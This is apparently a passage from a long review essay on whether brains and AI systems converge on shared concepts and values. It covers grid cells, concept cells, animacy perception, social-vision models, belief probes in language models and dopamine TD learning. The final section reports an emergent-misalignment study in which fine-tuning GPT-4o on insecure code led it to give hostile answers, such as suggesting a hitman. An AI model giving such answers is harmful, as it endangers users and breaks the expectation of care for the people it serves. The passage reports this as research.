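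Ma and Kragel found that vmPFC activity patterns for two changes of emotion had an average correlation of 0.080 when both changes followed the estimated grid axes, and 0.073 when one followed the axes and the other fell between them. The difference is small, but it appeared only for a period of 60 degrees and not for five other periods. The estimated orientation also carried over from phrases to faces and from faces to phrases, which suggests that the map concerns emotion and not the look of a face. With a second way of measuring the emotional space, however, it carried over only from phrases to faces.

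Ma and Kragel found no effect in the entorhinal cortex, but the scans were noisier there, so they may have missed a weak one. The location of the signal also varies between studies. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* tried grid orientations from several regions and found consistent effects for only two of them, one in the frontal pole and one in the entorhinal cortex. Another study found its grid-like code in the right parietal cortex. Testing more regions raises the risk of a false positive unless researchers correct for the number of tests. Without that correction, five independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one.

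Some experiments have found no grid-like code. Kaya and colleagues tested vowels, which lie approximately on a plane defined by how open the mouth is and how far back the tongue is. They recorded EEG from 22 Italian speakers listening to artificial sounds that glided across this plane in 30 directions. They found no clear 60-degree pattern, and the responses seemed to reflect ordinary phonetic features. This is some evidence against the reuse argument, because people move through vowel space several times a second whenever they listen to speech, but use the bird space only in the laboratory. However, EEG recorded during a quarter-second sound may miss a signal that fMRI can detect over several seconds.

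A failure to detect the grid signal in ordinary space is more troubling for the fMRI method. Kransberg, Markus and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*, scanned 64 adults who moved passively through a virtual room and remembered where objects were. The average grid signal was indistinguishable from zero (0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.091 between people). This is a preliminary report, and active navigation might have given a different result. But electrodes have picked up grid-like firing in people navigating virtual environments. If fMRI can miss grid cells in ordinary space, where the evidence for them is strongest, its failures elsewhere are also hard to interpret.

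Recordings from single neurons would be more convincing. *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (2018) cites evidence that place and grid cells can encode the pitch of a sound as well as location, but pitch is a single sensory dimension. As of 2022, according to *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, grid-like responses in higher cortical areas had been found only with human fMRI, in tasks with very few features.

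It is also unclear whether people use the code when they reason. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer*, people quickly applied what they had learned to a rotated version of a task, but the grid-like code took longer to rotate. Ma and Kragel found no clear relation between the grid-like signal and how well people's judgements agreed with the group's ratings. Neither result suggests that making a judgement depends on the code, though the code may still help store a map.

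### One grid, many possible axes

Even if the 60-degree signal comes from grid cells, it wouldn't reveal which concepts people used to describe the birds. One person might think of a bird's neck and legs separately, while another thinks of its overall size (neck plus legs) and its proportions (legs minus neck). With suitable units, the second pair of axes is the first pair turned by 45 degrees. Switching between them shifts every movement direction θ and the grid orientation φ by the same 45 degrees, so cos(6(θ − φ)) doesn't change and the signal fits both descriptions equally well.

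The signal does depend on the scale of the map. If a person's brain gave neck length twice as much weight as leg length, a regular lattice on that person's map would look stretched on the experimenters' map, and the 60-degree pattern would weaken. So a strong signal is some evidence that people represent roughly the plane the experimenters had in mind. But the experimenters chose that plane and trained people to tell its points apart.

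The emotion study offers better evidence of shared dimensions, though it comes from ratings and not from the grid signal. After the scan, participants rated every face and phrase for seven emotions, such as fear and happiness. Ma and Kragel used these ratings to arrange the stimuli so that similar ones were close together. The layout resembled the one based on valence and arousal, although nobody had specified those axes, and layouts were broadly similar across participants. But the participants had just spent a scanning session judging valence and arousal, which may have encouraged them to think in those terms.

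### Neurons that respond to a person or thing

Concept cells are neurons that respond to a particular person, place or thing however it is presented. They occur in the hippocampus and nearby regions, including the entorhinal cortex. The evidence comes from electrodes that doctors implant in some people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start.

*Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts the best-known example, from 2005, in which one neuron fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Researchers later found neurons that also responded to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

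Recordings suggest that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is less selective than a "grandmother cell", the 1960s idea of a cell that recognises one person. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. It may have represented the series rather than Aniston herself. Since patients see only a small selection of pictures, a neuron that seems to respond to only one person may also respond to many others that nobody has tested.

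Most researchers now think that a group of such cells represents each concept. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* explains that a photograph and a spoken name would each activate part of the group, which would then activate the rest. A minority of selective neurons are full concept cells, which respond to both a picture of something and its name. In a 2026 study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what it showed.

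The response of these cells can depend on a person's task as well as on what the person sees. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while 12 patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons also responded to a picture of something else, but only when the patient had to compare it with the concept the neuron usually responded to. For example, a neuron that responded to dogs could also respond to a picture of a cat when the patient had to compare the cat with a dog.

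Concept cells are among the best evidence that a brain can represent a concept as a separate variable. A face, a printed name and a voice saying the name have almost no sensory features in common, yet each is enough to activate the cell. This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, in which each part of a system is enough to recover the variable. But the link between Winfrey's face and the letters of her name exists only because people gave her that name, and a patient has to learn it. All human brains could therefore have concept cells even if the concepts those cells represent depend on what each person has learned.

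Rodents have cells for much more general categories. Kazanina and Poeppel (2023), in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, discuss border cells, which fire when an animal is next to a boundary. One cell fired along the west wall of a box and kept firing along the west edge after experimenters removed the walls, leaving a 60-centimetre drop. Another fired at a new wall that blocked the animal's path, but stopped when experimenters raised the wall out of the way. Object cells fire near any object, familiar or not, even in the dark.

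"Something that blocks my way" is a better candidate for a shared concept than a regular lattice. It groups things that look and feel different, applies to new cases at once, and would be useful to almost any animal that walks. What counts as blocking also depends on the animal's body. A drop that stops a rat would not stop a bat, so the two animals could share the category but include different things in it.

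### Theories that join space and concepts

Some theorists think concept cells and grid cells belong to a single system. Bellmund, Gärdenfors, Moser and Doeller proposed that people store knowledge in cognitive spaces, whose dimensions are properties such as sweetness or size. Similar things lie close together, and a concept such as "lemon" occupies a region. Place cells would mark locations in such a space, and grid cells would provide its coordinates. According to *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, the hippocampal system can switch between many of these spaces at different levels of detail.

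The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a model by Whittington and colleagues, explains how one set of coordinates could serve many subjects. It keeps the structure of a situation separate from its contents. In a family, for example, the structure is how mothers, sisters and aunts are related, and the contents are the particular people. Someone who knows the structure can infer that Carla is Ben's aunt after hearing only that Ana is Ben's mother and Carla is Ana's sister.

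*Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* describes a forerunner of the model, in which grid cells represent the structure and place cells combine it with what the animal senses. A step can be a movement or a relation, such as going from a person to that person's mother in a family tree, and the model can learn where each kind of step leads. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) reports that the model develops both place cells and grid cells, although Dorrell and Whittington note that its designers built in the division into grid modules.

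If this theory is right, it supports the idea that the brain reuses circuits, but it weakens the inference from shared circuits to shared concepts. The structural code is useful because it contains no information about particular people or things, so two minds could share it and reason about relations of the same form without having the same concepts.

Mok and Love start instead from how people learn categories. In their account, which they developed further in *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* (2023), the hippocampus sorts experiences into clusters, and a place cell represents one cluster. As an animal explores an open floor, its experiences are spread evenly. A limited number of clusters covers the floor most efficiently when their centres form a triangular lattice, like the centres of tightly packed coins. A grid cell then signals how close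 the animal is to the nearest centre.

This account fits better with natural abstractions, because the clusters depend on how things are distributed in the world. It also implies that the lattice is a special case, which the bird drawings would produce because the experimenters filled the space evenly. Real objects are spread unevenly. There are many cats and many dogs but hardly anything in between, so clusters should form around cats and around dogs, with no regular spacing. Dorrell and Whittington object that the account doesn't explain why the cells in a module have shifted copies of the same lattice.

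Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025), in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, derive grid, place and concept cells from one learning rule. The rule scores how strongly each state predicts another, where a state can be a place in a room or a word in a text:

SI(s, s′) = log SR(s, s′) − log P(s′)

SR(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after s, where each further step multiplies a visit's weight by γ (gamma), a number below 1. P(s′) is how common s′ is overall. If "Paris" is 20 times as common soon after "France" as it is elsewhere, it scores log 20, or about 3, higher than a word equally common everywhere. The model sets negative scores to zero and compresses the rest into a small number of units whose activity can't be negative.

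When Haga and colleagues applied the model to random walks in a square room, about 28 per cent of the units became grid cells. A version that favoured sparse activity produced place cells instead. They also applied the model to 124 million words of Wikipedia, and many units came to respond to words on one subject, such as games or presidents. The word "France" activated a "French" unit and a "country" unit, while "Berlin" activated a "German" unit and a "capital" unit. Switching off the "country" unit and switching on the "capital" unit could lead from "France" to "Paris". For such analogies, changing 2 of the 300 units worked about as well as changing all of them.

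However, the model produced a lattice-like code for space and concept-like units for words. The grid cells degraded when γ was 0.98 or lower, while the concept-specific units degraded when it was 0.95 or higher. The model's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so it had to be more than 50 steps for space and fewer than 20 for words. In both cases, the model learned from what tends to follow what. The word categories came from text that people wrote. Haga and colleagues say that it is unclear how a brain would learn such a code, and that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex may matter only while someone is learning a new meaning.

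### More than two dimensions

Most concepts vary in more than two ways, as the many dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices showed. A code for concepts would therefore have to work in many more than two dimensions.

Grid cells seem poorly suited to representing concepts. Dorrell and Whittington call them "a bespoke 2-dimensional system". When an animal runs along a line, its grid cells fire as if the line were a slice through a two-dimensional lattice. When bats fly or rats climb through a three-dimensional space, each cell fires in several scattered places that don't form a regular lattice. Most theories had predicted a densely packed lattice, like oranges stacked in a crate.

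Dorrell and Whittington report that the recordings also don't fit a model in which each grid module encodes a different flat projection of the space, as an architect describes a building with a floor plan and several elevations. A few modules could together encode many dimensions this way. But if the model were right, a cell that ignored one direction of a three-dimensional space would fire all the way along lines in that direction.

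Another answer is to model a cell's firing fields as particles that repel one another when very close and attract at slightly larger distances. On a flat surface, the particles settle into a triangular lattice. In three dimensions, they often get stuck in a less orderly arrangement, like the one seen in recordings. The model explains both results, but not how different cells in a module come to have matching lattices on a flat surface. It also gives no reason to expect a regular grid for objects that vary in ten ways.

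The 60-degree test can't resolve this because it relies on the space being two-dimensional. In *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?*, Kim and Maguire (2019) simulated several possible three-dimensional lattices and found that a version of the test based on movement direction was sensitive to only one of them.

Supporters of cognitive spaces can reply that people rarely need all the dimensions at once. Someone choosing a melon may care only about ripeness and price, and could map the melons on those two dimensions, then switch to another pair for the next decision. A flat grid would then be useful for reasoning about almost anything. But something other than the grid would have to select ripeness and price from everything the shopper knows about melons.

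## Agents: animacy, social scenes and beliefs

An agent is something that moves itself and pursues goals based on its beliefs. Someone watching two strangers in a park can see at once that they are alive and that they are talking to each other. It takes more work to realise that one of them is looking for a dog and wrongly believes the dog is behind the café. Detecting living things, recognising interactions and attributing beliefs are different abilities, and two minds could share one of them without the others.

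### Animacy in chicks and newborn babies

Researchers can hatch chicks in darkness and control the first thing they see. *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) found that such chicks preferred objects that moved by themselves to objects that moved because something had hit them. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) found that chicks also approach biological motion, shown as a few points of light on the body of a walking animal, even when the animal is a cat.

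The evidence from babies is thinner. Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) showed 48 newborns one object that moved steadily and another that changed speed, in *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*. In four small experiments, the babies preferred the changing object only when it sped up and then slowed down, and they spent only 55 per cent of their looking time on it. One positive result in four tests could be due to chance, but this is less likely because chicks prefer the same sequence.

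Faces attract newborn animals too. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews evidence that newborn babies, and chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face, prefer three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth. Some neurons in these chicks respond strongly to this pattern and much less when it is upside down or asymmetrical.

These animals might have a concept of a living thing, or only detectors for separate cues. One way to tell is to test whether seeing one cue changes what the animal expects about others. A chick with the concept should expect an object that starts moving by itself to be able to stop, turn and resist a push. The experiments measured only what attracted the chicks, so they can't show whether the chicks had such expectations. Di Giorgio and colleagues describe one result that suggests a detector. Chicks preferred objects that changed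 speed, but not when the moment of the change was hidden. An observer with the concept could still have inferred the change from the object's speed before and after.

Five-month-old babies come closer to passing this test. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes an experiment in which babies saw a box move either by itself or only when a hand pushed it. Those who had seen it move by itself were not surprised when it later reversed direction or stayed still when hit, but the others were. The paper also cites several studies in which self-initiated motion was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to treat an object as having a goal. So even in infancy, recognising that something moves itself is different from attributing a goal to it.

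Di Giorgio and colleagues favour the view that inborn sensitivity to simple cues draws babies' attention to living things, and that babies then learn the concept from what they see. If so, chicks and babies share a sensitivity that comes before the concept.

Even the shared starting point may not be convergence. The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* describes these mechanisms as probably ancient and well preserved, with signs of them even in fish. If chicks and babies inherited a detector from a common ancestor, it is not evidence that separately formed minds arrive at the same solution. It does suggest that the cues have been reliable for a very long time. For example, chicks prefer things that move upwards, and *A spontaneous gravity prior* points out that only animate objects can consistently move against gravity. This is better evidence that the world contains a useful distinction between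 living and lifeless things than that all minds will learn it.

### Recognising an interaction

In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed 240 inexperienced chicks two pairs of point-light hens, one walking face to face and the other back to back. Females spent slightly more time near the facing pair. Males had no preference, and the chicks' first choices were at chance. Zanon and colleagues think the females responded to the social meaning of the scene, because female chicks are generally more interested in social stimuli.

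They also mention that chicks tend to line up with the direction in which a point-light animal is walking. This allows a simpler explanation. Following either hen in the facing pair leads a chick towards the pair, while following either hen in the other pair leads it away, so a chick could end up near the facing hens without recognising an interaction.

In *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026) used light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 41 human infants aged 6 or 10 months. Areas towards the back of the temporal and parietal lobes responded more when two figures facing each other moved closer than when they moved apart. These areas did not overlap with those that responded to a single moving body, which suggests that detecting an agent and detecting an interaction are partly separate processes. However, the evidence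 at each sensor was modest, and the infants had already spent months watching people, so they may have learned to distinguish these scenes.

### Models and social videos

Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested whether artificial networks respond to social scenes as people do. They used 250 three-second videos of everyday social actions, which one group of people had rated and four other people had watched in an fMRI scanner. They compared the ratings and brain responses with the responses of 348 image models, 8 video models and more than 20 language models. The language models received human-written captions of the videos. For each model, they fitted a regression on 200 videos and tested its predictions on the other 50.

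The table shows how well the predictions correlated with people's ratings, for the language model and the image model with the highest average scores:

| Rating | Language model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Whether the people face each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Whether they are communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Whether they are acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| How pleasant the scene is | 0.69 | 0.72 |
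| How intense it is | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The image model did well on scene layout but poorly on joint action and emotional intensity. No video model was among the 30 best. Among the image models, size, architecture and training objective made no clear difference. The lack of a clear effect of size is some evidence against the shared pressure argument, under which we would expect larger models to match people more closely.

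The language models had an advantage because the caption writers had been told to describe "the actions and interactions of the people", so each caption contained a person's interpretation of the scene. Shuffling the words in each caption lowered the scores only for scene size and joint action. A model can therefore predict most of these ratings without representing who did what to whom, since "a man comforts a woman" and "a woman comforts a man" contain the same words.

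The brain recordings gave a different ranking. Many vision models reached the noise ceiling in the pathway that processes objects and scenes but did much worse in the lateral pathway, which responds to moving people. The best model overall, a video model, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 in areas selective for faces and places, but only 0.25 in two areas selective for social interaction. A set of hand-chosen features did slightly better in those two areas, at 0.26 and 0.29. Video models clearly outperformed image models in areas that process motion and bodies, and language models were not the best in any area. No model matched both the ratings and the brain responses.

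The order of processing didn't match either. Early layers best predicted early visual cortex, but the layers that best predicted the other areas examined were all at about the same depth. The correspondence between layers and brain stages in object vision therefore doesn't seem to extend to social vision.

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, found that many vision models lack information about where people are in three dimensions and which way they are facing. They described each video with 12 numbers, which gave the position and facing direction of each of the two people. These predicted people's ratings almost as well as 270 numbers describing the positions of all the joints. The joint positions did better than 99 per cent of vision models at predicting whether the two people were facing each other, and better than 76 per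 cent at predicting whether they were communicating. Leaving out depth made the predictions much worse. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models' responses raised the average correlation with people's ratings by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communicating.

Another follow-up, *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025), collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements of the same videos. It compared how people and models arranged the videos by similarity, and measured how much of the variance in people's judgements each model explained. The best caption embeddings reached 63 per cent of the noise ceiling and the best video model reached 58 per cent. V-JEPA 2.1, a recent model that learns by predicting parts of videos, reached 27 per cent.

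Garcia and Isik then trained V-JEPA 2.1 further on the human judgements, changing less than 2 per cent of its parameters. Its score on new videos rose to 78 per cent of the ceiling. Training on similarities between captions instead gave only 58 per cent, so the model had learned something from the judgements that the captions didn't supply. Training on the judgements also improved results on animations of two interacting shapes, which contain no people. A simple classifier trained on the model's responses to these animations was 81 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent before the extra training. People agree with one another about 83 per cent of the time.

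Since such a small adjustment was enough, the model probably already had most of the relevant information but did not organise videos by it. This fits Bosch and colleagues' prediction that a capable system may contain human concepts without giving them the importance people do. The success with moving shapes is more encouraging for natural abstractions, because it suggests people's judgements reflect something more general than how these particular videos look. But the 245 participants were mostly young people recruited through an American university, and people elsewhere might group the scenes differently.

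### Beliefs inside language models

The usual test of whether someone can attribute beliefs to others is a story about a character with a false belief. Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, somebody moves it to a green one. To predict where Maxi will look for it, a reader has to keep his belief separate from the chocolate's actual location.

A language model could give the right answer by imitating similar stories, so researchers have looked for the belief inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments of this kind on two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers gave the models false-belief stories and recorded their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads. They then fitted linear probes, which calculate a score

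w · a + b

from the activations a. The weights w and the constant b are chosen so that the score is positive when a given belief is present and negative when it isn't. Probes could distinguish what the character believed from what the reader knew.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. The researchers therefore tried steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs. Suppose w is (2, −1), b is 0 and the activations are (1, 3), which gives a score of −1. Adding 0.4 times w changes the activations to (1.8, 2.6) and the score to +1. If the model now answers as though Maxi held the other belief, the probe has found something that affects its reasoning. In the experiments, steering changed how well the models performed on belief tasks. Later work found that belief representations were more reliable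 in larger models.

Steering that improves a model's answers about beliefs can also change other activity in the model. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on 1,000 belief questions from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. Using probes for 45 mental activities, they found more activity related to perceiving emotion and less related to questioning and analysis. They concluded that emotional understanding produced the improvement, but the two could have increased together without one causing the other. A stronger test would block the emotional change during steering and check whether accuracy still improved.

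A model can also represent a belief without acting on it. The survey reports that leading language models match people on many belief tests, though small changes to the format can cause errors. It also reports that models that correctly predict what others will do don't always behave appropriately. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), models that process both images and text played a treasure hunt. In some trials, a model's movements did not match its stated belief about where the treasure was, apparently because it confused directions relative to itself with directions in the scene.

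Human brains also seem to represent other people's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) cites recordings of single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that carry information about those beliefs. But the match between brains and language models is weak evidence of independent convergence, since people wrote the text that the models learn from. That text is full of characters who are mistaken, deceived or uninformed, and a model has to track their beliefs to predict what they will say next.

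There is still good reason to think belief is more than a human convention. An observer can infer where Maxi believes the chocolate is from either what he says or which cupboard he opens. Once the observer knows his belief, hearing what he says helps little in predicting what he will do. Belief therefore comes close to meeting both conditions for a natural latent, and any system that had to predict people well would benefit from representing it. Bosch and colleagues point out that a hunting tiger has to represent where its prey is and what actions it can take in response. By the same reasoning, the tiger would also benefit from representing whether the prey has seen it.

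A simulation without human text could test whether a network can form something like the concept of a false belief by itself. Simulated animals would hide food and return for it later, and rivals would sometimes move the food while its owner was away. Researchers would train a network only to predict how the animals move, then look for a variable that tracks where each owner last saw its food. The network would have formed such a concept if changing this variable redirected the owner's predicted path but left the network's record of the food's true location unchanged.

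### Could circuits have predicted any of this?

Knowing that nearly all image networks have edge detectors would have helped little in predicting these results. The best image model in Garcia and colleagues' comparison predicted ratings of joint action much less well than a language model that had never processed an image. The shared filters gave the image networks similar low-level features, but did not cause them to organise those features around what people were doing together.

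Qin and Isik's results don't suggest that people use a lattice like that of grid cells, or a ring like the fly's, to judge a social scene. Their 12 numbers describe position and facing direction, which are close to the variables that grid cells and the fly's ring track for the animal itself. Someone who knew about those circuits might have guessed that the same variables would matter when watching others, but only because the variables are useful, not because the circuits use a lattice or a ring.

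Position and direction also reveal little about beliefs. Qin and Isik expect that recognising motives and intentions requires more than these features. Maxi would walk into the kitchen and face the blue cupboard in the same way whether he wrongly believed the chocolate was still there or knew it had gone and wanted a biscuit from the same cupboard. To tell the difference, an observer has to remember what Maxi saw before he left.

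## Values: shared learning machinery and what is valued

An observer can work out that Maxi wants chocolate without wanting any themselves. Two minds could share every concept in that story and still want different things, so having the same concepts doesn't mean they have the same values. The closest match between brains and machines on values is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a rule for learning from rewards.

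### Learning from prediction errors

A TD learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each state s. When it moves from state s to the next state s′, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the learner receives during the move, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the move went better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the learner lowers V(s).

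Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, the tone and the light both start with a value of 0, and the monkey corrects each value by half of the error. On the first trial, the move from tone to light produces no error, because both are still worth 0. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the light to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from tone to light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the tone to 0.225. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

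After many trials, the light has a value of 1 and the tone has a value of 0.9. Neither the light nor the juice produces an error. The tone comes without warning, so it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice does not arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave in much the same way. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, summarise the standard evidence that these neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward and less to an expected one. The neurons also come to respond to cues that predict a reward, and their firing drops when an expected reward doesn't arrive. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that the responses of monkey dopamine neurons in a multi-step task also matched the size of the TD error.

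Brains and engineers did not reach this rule entirely independently. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how experiments on animal learning inspired the mathematical models that led to TD learning. Engineers were partly imitating what animals do, although they didn't copy the neurons.

A later match is more impressive because AI researchers had the idea before neuroscientists did. They had improved artificial agents by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that dopamine neurons do something similar, with some encoding optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones.

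Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A neuron that gives positive and negative errors equal weight will settle on a prediction of 5. One that gives positive errors four times as much weight will settle on 8, where the positive error of 2, multiplied by 4, balances the negative error of 8. One with the opposite bias will settle on 2. Together, such neurons carry information about how much the reward varies. Dabney and colleagues found strong evidence for this code in recordings from mice, and *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar evidence from single neurons in the primate cortex.

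### Challenges to the prediction-error account

In standard TD models, the modeller chooses how much an animal learns from each trial. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that this amount increases in proportion to the time between rewards. They trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with either one minute or ten minutes between trials. The one-minute group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the ten-minute group about 9, so both took about the same total time, even though the one-minute group received about ten times as many rewards. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group.

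Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which each reward triggers learning about which cues came before it. The dispute is still open. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends this kind of model against an experiment that seemed to favour prediction errors, because the animals may have treated several cues as equivalent.

Other researchers question whether dopamine is mainly about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues with no value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions as "value-free". *The phantastic organ* argues that dopamine reflects confidence in a plan. An unexpected reward usually raises that confidence, so this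 account and the reward account often make the same predictions.

If these researchers are right, dopamine matches TD learning less closely than it first seemed. We could also infer even less from dopamine about what an animal values, because it would respond to surprises unrelated to reward.

### The same rule with different rewards

The formula for δ is the same whatever r rewards. A robot rewarded for putting socks into a drawer and one rewarded for taking them out could run programs that differ only in the line that assigns the reward. After training, the first would give a high value to states that lead to a full drawer, and the second to states that lead to an empty one.

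Campbell and colleagues came close to changing that line in a living brain. They altered dopamine neurons in mice so that light would excite their fibres, then used pulses of light in place of a natural reward. Light followed one odour on 75 per cent of trials. Over time, the mice developed a dopamine response to that odour and a dip when the expected light didn't come. These effects were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the stimulation was weak and confined to one side of the brain.

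They also stimulated neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, in mice that had learned nothing about the task. Dopamine rose when these neurons became more active and fell when they became less active, which is roughly what the term γV(s′) − V(s) requires. The circuit seems to calculate this difference for whatever value signal it receives.

Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from the responses, so a reward two seconds away would be worth about 28 per cent of an immediate one. One earlier study of mice had found 0.56, but another had found about 0.9. The circuit may therefore help determine how strongly a mouse prefers immediate rewards, but it doesn't determine what those rewards are.

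In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) cites experiments in which monkeys and rodents repeated actions only because those actions led to direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Mice and monkeys both value water because they need it to survive. Such agreement comes from shared needs, and two species could have the same dopamine circuit without valuing the same things.

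Shared learning machinery could still produce some agreement about means. A key that opens both a larder and a workshop will gain value for a learner that wants food and for one that wants tools. But the two would use the key for different purposes, and if there were only one key, their agreement would lead them to compete for it.

### The things people care about and human values

Wentworth separates the things people care about from human values themselves. In a comment on a 2021 summary of the natural abstraction hypothesis, he called it highly likely that the "inputs" to human values are natural abstractions. He raised his probability that both this claim and the hypothesis are true from about 70 per cent to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ widely between cultures.

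Liberty is an example of such an input. Two people can agree about which of two countries has more liberty and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. They need a shared concept of liberty to have that disagreement. The concept could be natural even if no particular trade-off between liberty and safety is.

If a person's values are a weighted sum of liberty, safety, friendship and so on, the weights look arbitrary to a mind that doesn't already share them. Such a trade-off may be no more natural than the mixture of speed and temperature in Chan, Lang and Jenner's example of a gear.

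However, human values are also facts about people, and they show up in many of their choices. Someone who has seen what a family spends money on can make a good guess at how they spend their weekends. An AI system that had to predict people would benefit from learning how much weight they give to different things, even if those weights were arbitrary. Such a system would plausibly represent human values, at least those of the people in its data. Because values differ across cultures, it would have to learn many sets of weights instead of one.

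According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, if most AI systems represented human values in a simple way, aligning them would mainly mean pointing them at that representation, and even crude methods might work. They add that if most systems didn't represent values this way, shared concepts would still make it easier to understand what happens inside them.

### A learning system steered by innate drives

Chan, Lang and Jenner also mention a critique by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argues that work on natural abstractions misses the most important obstacles to alignment. His reasoning draws on his theory of the brain, which divides it into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with almost no knowledge of the world and learns from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits for drives such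 as hunger, pain avoidance and social instincts. It trains the learning system by sending it rewards and other signals.

The steering system can react only to simple signals, such as a smile or a warm touch, and has no concept of friendship. The attraction of newly hatched chicks to face-like patterns could be an inborn reaction of this kind. But the learning system learns to predict the steering system's reactions, so eventually the mere thought of a friend can feel good. On this account, an adult's values depend on both the learning system, which supplies the concepts, and the steering system, which determines which of them come to matter.

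So engineers could build a learning system much like the human one that could form a concept of friendship without having any drive that made friendship rewarding. Natural abstractions would help such a system understand what people want but would give it no reason to care. Byrnes therefore thinks researchers need to work out how human social instincts operate and what drives to give an AI system.

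Someone can therefore represent a value without being motivated by it. A swindler who preys on lonely people needs to understand loneliness and kindness well. We could test whether someone represents kindness by asking them to sort kind acts from unkind ones, but to find out whether it motivates them, we would have to see what they do when being kind means giving something up.

Byrnes's theory applies best to AI systems that learn from rewards as animals do. Language models first learn to imitate human text, which is full of people acting on their values, and only later receive training that rewards particular answers. A model might pick up values and concepts together from the text. Researchers can test how closely the two are linked by changing a model's behavior and looking at what changes inside it.

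### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about their husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. The original model never gave such answers. The more capable GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50 per cent of the time.

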